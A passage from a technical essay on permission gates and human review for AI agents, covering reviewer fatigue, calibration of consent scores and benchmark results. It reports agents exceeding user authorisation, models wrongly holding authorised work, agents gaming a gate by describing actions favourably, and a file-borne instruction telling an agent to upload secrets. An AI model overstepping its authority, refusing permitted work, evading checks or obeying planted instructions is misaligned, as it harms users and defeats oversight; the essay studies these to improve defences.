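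Plans are still a promising way to ask for consent. The accounts agent could show the manager a list of the 40 invoices it intends to pay, with payees and amounts, and ask her to remove any she doesn't want paid. Someone else would still have to verify the changed account.

### Whether experts catch more

People who are good at a job can still be unreliable at checking a machine's work, though skill probably helps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

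Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but they probably spent some of the extra time making the repair.

A visible failure made people more alert only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but these results suggest that one warning at the start of a shift won't keep a reviewer alert for long.

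In medicine, even very experienced radiologists follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

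A consent score shown to a reviewer is a suggestion of the same kind. If the request for (d) is labelled "92% likely to be authorised", the reviewer may look less carefully for the missing instruction.

Explaining the AI's suggestion to the reviewer may not help much. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude in their review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that explanations can make a system more acceptable without improving decisions, but that getting people to verify the advice reduces complacency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

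Most of this evidence is about medical judgements, so it is only a rough guide to payments. But it suggests that a company gains more from a reviewer who phones the supplier than from one who studies the agent's reasons for trusting the new account.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

Even good reviewers need enough time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can examine it. If a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and the gate escalates 10% of the calls, people must review 100 calls an hour (50 × 20 × 0.10).

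If each review takes t minutes, the work that arrives each hour would keep this many people fully busy:

100t / 60

Reviewing 100 requests an hour takes 1.7 people if each review lasts one minute, 5 people if it lasts three minutes and 16.7 if it lasts ten. The company needs more people than that because requests don't arrive evenly. Five people could complete exactly 100 three-minute reviews an hour, but they could never make up the time lost when they had nothing to review, so the queue would keep growing.

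In the table, every reviewer is busy about 83% of the time. The waits come from Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average.

| Minutes per review | Reviewers on duty | Average wait for a reviewer | Reviews per person in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 minutes | 400 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 minutes | 133 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 minute | 40 |

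Seventeen people could also keep up with the ten-minute reviews, but the average wait would be about 27 minutes. None of these figures allow for breaks, holidays or night shifts.

The one-minute option takes little time per review, but each person would do 50 reviews an hour and could, early in a shift, reach the range where testers in Anthropic's study caught only 5%. Alert fatigue may begin much sooner. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than ten. That study relied partly on self-reports and can't show that the alerts were the cause.

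Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue would do to a gate. A reviewer who has completed n reviews catches a dangerous action with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

In the formula, C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the catch rate is 100% up to the 25th review, then falls to 50% after 50 reviews and to its minimum of 20% after 65. Someone doing 50 reviews an hour would reach that minimum in 78 minutes. The formula has no term for recovery after a break.

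Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. With C at 25, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. These are simulation results and, as Turan makes clear, they follow from the assumed fatigue curve. But if real reviewers tire similarly, a needless escalation also makes later reviews less reliable, which increases h in the earlier calculation.

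Reducing escalations helps more than speeding up reviews. If the gate escalated 1% of calls instead of 10%, three people could do ten-minute reviews with an average wait of about two minutes. Fewer escalations could also save a lot of money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

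### What Singapore's framework asks

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives fairly detailed guidance on when and how people should review an agent's actions. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and this guidance is separate from the MAS guidelines for financial institutions. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
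- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Taken literally, the second item would send even the 480-euro payment in (b) to a person. Elsewhere, the framework gives payments above a preset amount as an example of actions for which an agent might need approval. A company with many small invoices will need such a threshold, or its reviewers will spend most of their day on payments that can do little harm.

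The framework also recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. Reviewers should have the expertise to judge the action and know how agents typically fail. Organisations should also monitor agents automatically, and deny an action by default if they can't reach the approver.

To check whether reviews still work, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. It says that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping and that short response times may be a sign of bias or fatigue. But a low override rate could also mean that the agent is usually right, and short response times could mean that the cases are easy.

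A company can learn more by putting known bad requests into the queue, much as Anthropic did with the testers. If it plants 50 false payment requests over a few months and reviewers stop 40, the catch rate for that kind of request is probably between about 67% and 89%. Reviewers should know that the tests happen but not when, and the planted payments must not be able to go through.

### The request, the answer and the record

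A good request for (c) would give the clerk the amount and reason for the payment, point out that yesterday's change of bank details is unverified, and ask the clerk to call the supplier's old phone number. IMDA describes a similar approach at the technology company Tencent, whose coding agent explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language.

IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. For high-risk actions, the gate should probably show the facts first and its score only after the reviewer has answered.

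Clear facts won't help every reviewer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without looking at readily available contrary evidence from those who know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. Stating the date of the change helps a clerk who would not have opened the supplier's record, but it helps less if the clerk already knows about the change and assumes the system has dealt with it. Approving the payment without calling would be harder if the clerk had to enter the name of the person they spoke to and the last four digits of the account number that person read out.

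Reviewers also need more options than approving or rejecting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes LangChain, a widely used agent toolkit that lets people approve, edit or reject each call. With an edit option, the manager could take (c) out of a batch of 40 invoices and approve the other 39.

The gate should never treat silence as approval of an escalated action. If the clerk doesn't answer, the gate should keep holding (c) and pass the question to a deputy with the same authority. After a set time, the request should expire, and the agent should have to make a new one with current facts.

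Approvals should expire too. At Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. A suspicious variation still triggers a new request. Permanent approval is convenient for reading documentation but much too broad for payments. Approval of (c) should cover only that payment and expire at the end of the day.

**A second reviewer** adds less when both reviewers make the same mistakes, as they often do. Two people who each catch 60% of bad payments would together catch 84% if their mistakes were unrelated, but fewer if their mistakes overlapped. In the tester study, people caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses; they would have caught about 16 if the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated. To reduce overlap on payment (c), one person could phone the supplier while another compares the invoice with the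 original order. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

**Proof of who approved an action** makes it possible to hold someone responsible. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a log entry containing the risk, the level of oversight required, whether the action met that level and, optionally, a reference to an accountable person. It is an individual's draft, not an internet standard. IMDA describes a working example at the data-privacy company Terminal 3, where the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly payroll run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

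A credential like this can prove who gave the agent approval, but not whether that person read the request. For (c), the company should also keep the phone system's record of the call, because a clerk in a hurry could copy the account digits from the invoice without making the call.

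## Whether the scores match what happens

A company can check its scores against a record of who approved what and what happened next. Calibration is the agreement between scores and outcomes. Consent and materiality scores need separate checks because their outcomes differ.

A consent score is calibrated if about 90% of the actions scored near 0.9 have valid consent. The company can check this by asking the person after the action, preferably before they know how it turned out, and comparing their answer with their original instruction. A manager who has just heard that a payment reached a fraudster may not want to say that she agreed to it, and one who likes the result may approve it in hindsight.

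A materiality estimate is calibrated if the predicted loss matches the actual loss among actions that went wrong. Actions that went well caused no loss to compare with the prediction. Suppose the company predicted a loss of 50 euros for each mistaken small payment, and 20 such mistakes last year cost it 1,800 euros instead of the predicted 1,000. Its estimates were too low on average, but if 19 of the mistakes cost 20 euros each and one cost 1,420, most of the estimates were too high and one was far too low. The company should look at the largest losses as well as the total. For payments like (c), it may wait years for a single fraud, so it would need loss records from banks or insurers.

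Checking only the expected loss could miss two errors that cancel out. A grader that estimates half the true chance of a mistake and twice the true loss still gets the expected loss right. Its estimates will still be wrong wherever the gate uses either one alone, such as in a rule about payments above a certain loss.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure for weather forecasts in 1950 that also works for consent scores. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

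Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of actions, p is the consent score, and o is 1 if the action had valid consent and 0 if it didn't. A perfect grader gets 0, and a grader that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

The table compares two invented graders on the four invoice actions and a fifth, (e), paying an invoice that isn't due yet. In this example, the manager wanted the draft, the new bank account in (c) is genuine, and she never agreed to (d) or (e).

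| Action | Valid consent? | Cautious grader | Squared error | Confident grader | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Pay 480 euros | Yes | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| (c) Pay 48,000 euros | Yes | 0.63 | 0.137 | 0.98 | 0.000 |
| (a) Draft a reply | Yes | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| (e) Pay an invoice early | No | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.96 | 0.922 |
| (d) Send the ledger | No | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.903 |
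| Brier score | | | 0.081 | | 0.365 |

Both graders score every action with consent higher than every action without it. But a gate that releases anything scoring at least 0.90 would release only (b) with the cautious grader, and all five actions, including the ledger, with the confident one.

A grader that gave every action 0.60 would have a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the confident grader's. It would also be perfectly calibrated on this set, because three of the five actions had consent. But it would give the ledger the same score as an ordinary invoice. A useful grader has to rank actions well and be calibrated, and a low Brier score requires both.

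Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. If past outcomes show that actions scored 0.96 by the confident grader have consent only 30% of the time, the company can replace 0.96 with 0.30. It needs far more than five outcomes to do this. Even if a score of 0.95 is exactly right, usually between 184 and 196 of every 200 actions with that score will have consent. The Brier score gives the same weight to a mistake about 480 euros as to one about 48,000 euros, so the company should check large payments separately.

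### DelegationBench

Much of the published evidence on consent judgements comes from tests in which third parties decide the right answer. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) wrote 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students each chose one of these four options for every scenario. Pochampally compared the majority label with the choices of ten models from five families, each tested five times on every scenario.

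The three students often disagreed. They all chose the same label in 79 scenarios, two of them agreed in 70, and the other seven had no majority. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four options to choose. The labels are therefore a rough guide to what a real user would accept. They also come from outsiders, so agreement with them doesn't show that scores are calibrated against the user's actual consent.

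Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best, matching the majority label 73.4% of the time. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B did worst, at 50.6%. Asking for permission every time would have scored 47.7%. When two of the three students agreed on a label, the third matched them between 74% and 80% of the time.

Pochampally also calculated Brier scores by comparing how often each model chose each option with how the students voted. The same two models came first and last, at 0.336 and 0.648. These scores cover four options, so they can't be compared with those in the invoice table. They also measure how consistently a model repeats a choice, since no model had to state a probability. Nine of the ten models chose to act more often than the students did, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

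### What a keyword rule shows about agreement

High agreement with the majority label can come from bad reasons, such as matching keywords. Pochampally showed this with a three-line rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing facts. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. The rule matched the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did.

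The two scenarios in each of the benchmark's 48 matched pairs are meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The keyword rule changed its decision in only 9 pairs, while each model became less willing to act, as the design intended, in between 22 and 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so its 69.1% agreement with people isn't evidence that it would work elsewhere. It does show that a grader can agree with people fairly often while ignoring facts that should change its decision.

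Responding to more pairs isn't always better, however. The students' own votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs, fewer than for any model. The gap was widest for scope:

| What changes within the pair | Fall in how often models acted | Fall in the share of majority labels to act |
|---|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for this action | 78 to 100 points | 8 points |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points | 10 points |
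| Nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 points | 10 points |
| Other people will see the result | −2 to 17 points | 0 points |

In one scope pair, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting to 3 pm or only to check the next day's calendar for clashes. The agent proposes to move the meeting in both cases. Every model was less willing to act when the user had asked only for the check, but most students still let the agent move the meeting. The models were supposed to match the students' judgement, but they were stricter about consent here. A company may well prefer that strictness for payments.

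Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model, but it didn't change its decision in any of the 12 pairs where the stakes rose. If it treats payments the same way, it would be a poor choice for judging them, because a 48,000-euro payment needs more care than a 480-euro one.

The results for single features are rough. Each feature's pairs come from only three families of scenarios, and Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. With those pairs excluded, the effect of stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

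### Different wording, different answers

Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios in five formats, including a reordered list of options, a policy-style version and an open question. The options meant the same thing in every format, but GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting changed by as much as 52.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8's rate changed by at most 4.2 points.

A company chooses its threshold while using one particular prompt. If somebody later edits the grader's instructions, the old threshold may release many more actions, even though the model and the actions are the same. Varying the order of the options is an easy improvement that brought every model closer to the students' votes, though Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the majority label slightly less often.

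### Judging an action and taking it

A model may also be more cautious when judging an action than when acting. Pochampally gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. The models had to decide what to do without seeing a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 40.0% to 6.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 19.2% to 15.8%.

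The two settings differed in several ways, including the response format and whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't show the cause. But a model's comments on proposed actions are weak evidence of how often it will check with its user.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a similar gap for dangerous actions. They collected 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky and tested each model in three ways:

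- When they described the risk in general terms, the models recognised it more than 98% of the time.
- When they showed the models the actual record of the agent's steps, recognition fell to an average of 78.2%.
- When they put the models in the same situation just before the risky step, the models avoided the risk in only 13.3% of cases on average.

Most of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The design also exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that labeled everything risky would have passed the first two tests. And the researchers chose cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, which makes a low score on the third test much more likely.

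As a remedy, Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each proposed action, after a step that summarised the situation in general terms. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised the share of safe runs from 18.3% to 79.6%, while only adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt raised it to 55.2%. A model seems to apply its knowledge better when it has no task to finish, which supports keeping a gate's grader separate from the agent.

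### Explicit rules

The gaps in DelegationBench almost disappeared when a written policy settled the question. Pochampally tested three models on 96 such cases. In one example, a calendar policy allows rescheduling if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Accuracy, averaged over cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. The models made six errors in total, all of them asking when they should have acted. They also made the right decision at all 17 points adapted from an existing test of customer-service agents, where the shop's policy requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it.

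In a related experiment, the user refused permission, and no model took the refused action in 268 attempts. The agent in the Cincinnati laboratory did override a refusal, but only hours later and after an ambiguous message, conditions that these short tests did not reproduce.

So a company gains a lot by writing specific rules where it can. "Ask before paying any account that changed in the last seven days" leaves a model much less to judge than "be careful with new bank details". But the written cases were simple and supplied every fact, and an agent in a real company may not know when the details changed.

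DelegationBench has other limits. Pochampally invented the scenarios, so they can't show how often such situations occur. The students' majority label was "refuse" only once and "ask for a missing fact" only eight times, too few to compare models on either label. Two of the ten models also had incomplete runs in the test with tools.

### An independent test of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's permission gate. They wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precise they were, how many items they could cover and whether they concerned a live system. A fixed policy determined which items each request authorised the agent to touch. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised the agent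 to cancel only that user's job for that ticket.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode released 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. The 95% interval is 73.8% to 87.4%, allowing for the fact that several actions can come from one request.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | Authorised | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
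| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

File edits inside the project never reach the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead, and auto mode allowed the edit. This gap matters for companies that control live systems through files in a project folder. But the test environment probably exaggerates it, because deleting a line from a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from cloud storage. The storage task accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be about 64%.

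Anthropic's own figure for the classifier was 17%. File edits explain only a small part of the difference, and the test cases explain much more. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items with almost identical names side by side. They stress that the two rates aren't comparable. Anthropic's rate probably understates misses in daily use, since its set couldn't include overeager actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues' rate is probably too high for daily use, because most requests don't have a forbidden target one character away from the right one.

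The classifier also lacked needed facts, such as who owned a job, because it doesn't receive tool results. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes a test of this problem using pairs of cases that end in exactly the same action, with proper authorisation in only one. Three models given only the tool, the target and the parameters could almost never tell the two cases apart when the difference depended on how far someone had delegated authority. Better calibration therefore can't make up for a missing instruction or approval record.

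Higher stakes made auto mode stricter without making it much more accurate. When a request concerned a live system, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. When the judgement of consent is poor, a threshold that rises with materiality makes the gate block more actions whether or not the user consented to them.

The study used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request once. Another Claude model judged whether each action was authorised. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. The test took place in April 2026, before the classifier was changed in August. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Both results could be true, since a gate can miss most subtle overreach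 and still do better than people who approve nearly everything.

### Gates that hold too much

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found the opposite problem. Its 106 scenarios describe the moment before an agent acts at work and the evidence available. The right answer is to proceed in 56 and to hold in 50. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly released 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

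Many scenarios copy a well-known failure. One resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government used averaged income to issue unlawful debt notices. The agent must decide whether to send notices to 12,400 people even though a legal review has called the method unlawful. Every model correctly held the action. In a reversed version, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure. Only 6 of the 30 combinations released it. Overall, the models were right 98.5% of the time on the original incidents and 63.8% on the reversed ones.

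The models may have reacted to the familiar story instead of the evidence, but Serdar and Mertayak don't claim to have shown this. They set the right answers themselves, and when they used the majority view of three other raters instead, the gap between original and reversed incidents shrank from about 35 points to 4. The general pattern remained the same, with the models wrongly holding 41.1% of authorised actions and wrongly releasing 0.36% of unsafe ones.

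The instructions may also be part of the cause. The models were told to ask only when an action was materially risky, with "external", "sensitive" and "costly" listed among the signs of risk. A debt notice is arguably all three, however good the evidence behind it. Serdar and Mertayak didn't test other wordings, and DelegationBench suggests the wording could make a large difference.

Two other benchmarks mostly found agents doing too much. Pochampally describes AuthorizationBench, an anonymous paper under review, which turns 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they asked the user first. Ordinary pressure to finish the task caused more overreach than planted instructions did. Serdar and Mertayak report that in UnderSpecBench, which gives coding agents vague instructions, 55.8%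 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

| Test | Who decided the right answer | Unauthorised or unsafe actions released | Authorised or safe actions held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's March tests of auto mode | Employees who refused or flagged actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | A fixed policy, applied by a model | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Pochampally, judging only | The majority of three students | 20% to 59% | 19% to 29% |
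| Serdar and Mertayak | The researchers | 1.0% | 28.1% |

Miss rates from 1% to 81% can't all describe the same ability. Serdar and Mertayak's models were given the relevant evidence, while the classifier in auto mode saw only commands and the user's messages. Each test's designers also chose how hard to make the cases. A company can't assume any of these rates applies to its own gate, so it has to test that gate on its own agents' actions.

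### What 17% and 0.4% mean in practice

Anthropic's 17% stands for about 9 misses among 52 actions. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of miss rates that fit such a result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 of 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. This interval reflects only chance in which 52 actions ended up in the set, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the set left out subtler cases.

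As with AgentTrust's alarms, the share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a gate that misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones will block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Only about one block in six will be correct.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
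|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

Using either end of the interval for the miss rate barely changes the middle row, which would have 7 or 9 correct blocks instead of 8.

A score can lose its calibration in the same way when it moves from a test to real use. Suppose half the actions in a test are dangerous and a risk score of 90% is perfectly calibrated there, so dangerous actions with this score outnumber harmless ones by 9 to 1. Now suppose only 1 in 1,000 real actions is dangerous, but dangerous and harmless actions otherwise look the same as in the test. Harmless actions are now 999 times as common as dangerous ones, so the ratio at this score becomes 9 to 999, and the true probability of danger is about 0.9%. The ranking of actions is unaffected, but a threshold that relied on the 90% would be badly wrong.

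### Blocked actions leave no outcome

To measure these rates on its own actions, a company has to know how the actions turned out. If the gate releases payment (c), the company will eventually learn whether the supplier got the money, but if the gate blocks it and nobody investigates, the company never finds out whether the block stopped a fraud or delayed a genuine payment. Lenders similarly can't see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

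A false block can therefore repeat indefinitely. Suppose the grader wrongly scores payments as high-risk whenever the supplier uses a certain online bank. The gate blocks those payments, so the records never contain a successful one, and training the grader on the records won't correct the error. The problem is milder for released actions, but the company may still wrongly record a payment as authorised because nobody complained about it.

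The company can estimate how many of its blocks were mistaken by auditing a random sample of them. It investigates each sampled action fully, for example by phoning the supplier. It doesn't have to release a suspicious 48,000-euro payment to see what happens, though for trivial actions a trial release may be the easiest check. If the gate blocked 400 actions last month and an audit of 50 finds that 40 were harmless, about 320 of the blocks were probably mistaken, with a 95% range of roughly 270 to 355. The sample has to be random because staff who picked the most suspicious cases would find too many real dangers and overestimate the gate's accuracy.

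Released actions need audits too, but a simple random sample finds few dangerous ones. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, the gate releases fewer than 2 of them among more than 9,950 actions, so a random audit of 500 released actions would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one. The company can instead sample large payments and borderline scores more often and correct for this when it adds up the results. If it audits one in two large payments and one in a hundred small ones, each bad large payment it finds counts as 2 and each bad small one as 100.

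Pochampally used this method to check an automatic rule that decided whether a model's tool call matched the intended action. Two reviewers examined 100 calls that the rule had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without seeing the rule's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all 1,133 calls, the reviewers estimated that 94.6% and 96.4% matched, respectively. The rule had accepted only 57.9%, mostly because it rejected calls with harmless formatting differences. Auditors of a gate should also work without seeing its score.

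### A threshold with a guarantee

Once a company has enough known outcomes, it can choose a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the expected loss on the next action below a chosen limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

The company first collects n past actions with known outcomes that nobody used to train the grader. It then defines a loss for each action, between 0 and some maximum B, that can never rise when the gate gets stricter. Finally, it picks the most permissive threshold for which

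(total loss on the n actions + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The extra B allows for the next action, whose outcome nobody knows yet, by assuming that it will cause the greatest possible loss. If the next action comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, so its expected loss can't exceed their average.

Suppose the company wants a miss rate of at most 5% and has 199 known dangerous actions. The loss is 1 for each action the gate would release and 0 for each it would stop, so B is 1. With k misses, the condition is (k + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so the company should choose the most permissive threshold that would have released at most 9 of the 199. A 1% limit would need at least 99 known dangerous actions, even if the gate stopped all of them, so a set the size of Anthropic's 52 would be too small.

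The calculation has to use only dangerous actions. If it used all actions and 10 in 10,000 were dangerous, a gate that released everything would have an average loss of 0.1% and would meet a limit of 1%.

Losses can also be measured in euros, so the guarantee accounts for their size. This method also needs a lot of data when losses are rare and large. If a payment can lose at most 50,000 euros and the company will accept an average loss of 5 euros per payment, it needs at least 9,999 past payments, even if none of them caused a loss.

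The guarantee is an average, so it may not hold for every group of actions. A gate could miss 2% of dangerous small payments and 40% of dangerous large ones and still stay below 5% overall, if most of the dangerous payments were small. The company can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for large payments, if it has enough cases.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that past and future actions come from the same source. A set of only released actions violates it from the start because the gate has removed the suspicious ones, so the company needs its random audits to add them back. New suppliers, new kinds of task or an agent that has learned which requests get through can break the assumption later. If the company knows exactly how the mix has changed, for example that large payments have become twice as common, it can give large payments more weight. It usually doesn't know this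 when an agent starts doing something new.

A change to the grader is easier to handle than a change to the agent. Serdar and Mertayak warn that their results may not carry over when a provider updates a model, and a threshold may not either. But if the company has kept the old actions and everything the grader saw, it can rescore them with the new version and recalculate the threshold within a day. When the agent changes, old cases are not enough, because the new agent may propose actions that the old one never would. The company then has to collect new outcomes, and until it has enough, it should escalate more actions and rely on fixed limits for large payments.

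## How the scores are gamed

In most of the tests described so far, nobody had adapted the wording or timing of the actions to the gate. Gaming means changing what the gate scores, or how it scores, to improve the score without reducing the risk. For example, a fraudster might wait eight days after a change to bank details because the company's rule covers changes in the last seven. Gaming does not include honest errors, such as a grader misreading a supplier's name and giving payment (c) too high a consent score.

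The difference between honest errors and gaming matters when a company predicts its future losses. As long as the mix of actions stays the same, honest errors should be about as common next year as last year. Gaming shifts the mix towards actions the gate misjudges, so the miss rate can rise sharply even if the grader doesn't change.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control (quoted in full in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

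El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, state the law more precisely. They write the true goal G as the measure M plus a discrepancy ξ:

G = M + ξ

For a gate, M is how safe an action looks from its score and G is how safe it really is. Pushing M very high is useless for G under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large discrepancies between M and G are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines both forms by the average of G among cases where M is above a level m. As m rises, this average stays below some value short of G's maximum in the weak form, and falls to G's minimum in the strong form.

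Suppose 1% of an agent's possible plans are dangerous but score higher than any safe plan. If the agent picks one plan at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing a dangerous one. If it generates 100 plans at random and picks the one with the best score, the chance rises to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even if nobody intends any harm.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target. In the regressional kind, the measure is imperfect, so the best-scoring action owes part of its score to luck. In the extremal kind, the relationship between the measure and the goal breaks down outside the usual range. For example, a long history of paid invoices may be a good sign until a supplier sends 400 in a month. The causal kind explains the eight-day wait. Old accounts are usually safer, but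 leaving a fraudulent account alone for a week doesn't make it safe. In the adversarial kind, somebody sets out to beat the measure. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to fix, because a designer who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it, though that correction won't stop a fraudster who changes tactics.

### Agents that take an easier route

Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent may treat a gate like any other obstacle and look for a way around it. It can affect its own score by describing the action favourably or by choosing steps that score low.

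An agent could describe payment (c) as "a routine payment to an existing supplier". A grader that receives only the user's messages and the proposed action, as in auto mode, doesn't see this description or the files and web pages that may have misled the agent. In an example from Anthropic, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The grader can block this without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the upload.

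That works because the upload looks wrong by itself, but payment (c) doesn't. The grader's input would contain the manager's instruction to clear the overdue invoices, followed by a payment of 48,000 euros to an account number. It wouldn't show whether the invoice was genuine or overdue, or that the account had changed the day before. It would be better for the gate to look up these facts in records the agent can't edit than to give the grader the agent's description of them.

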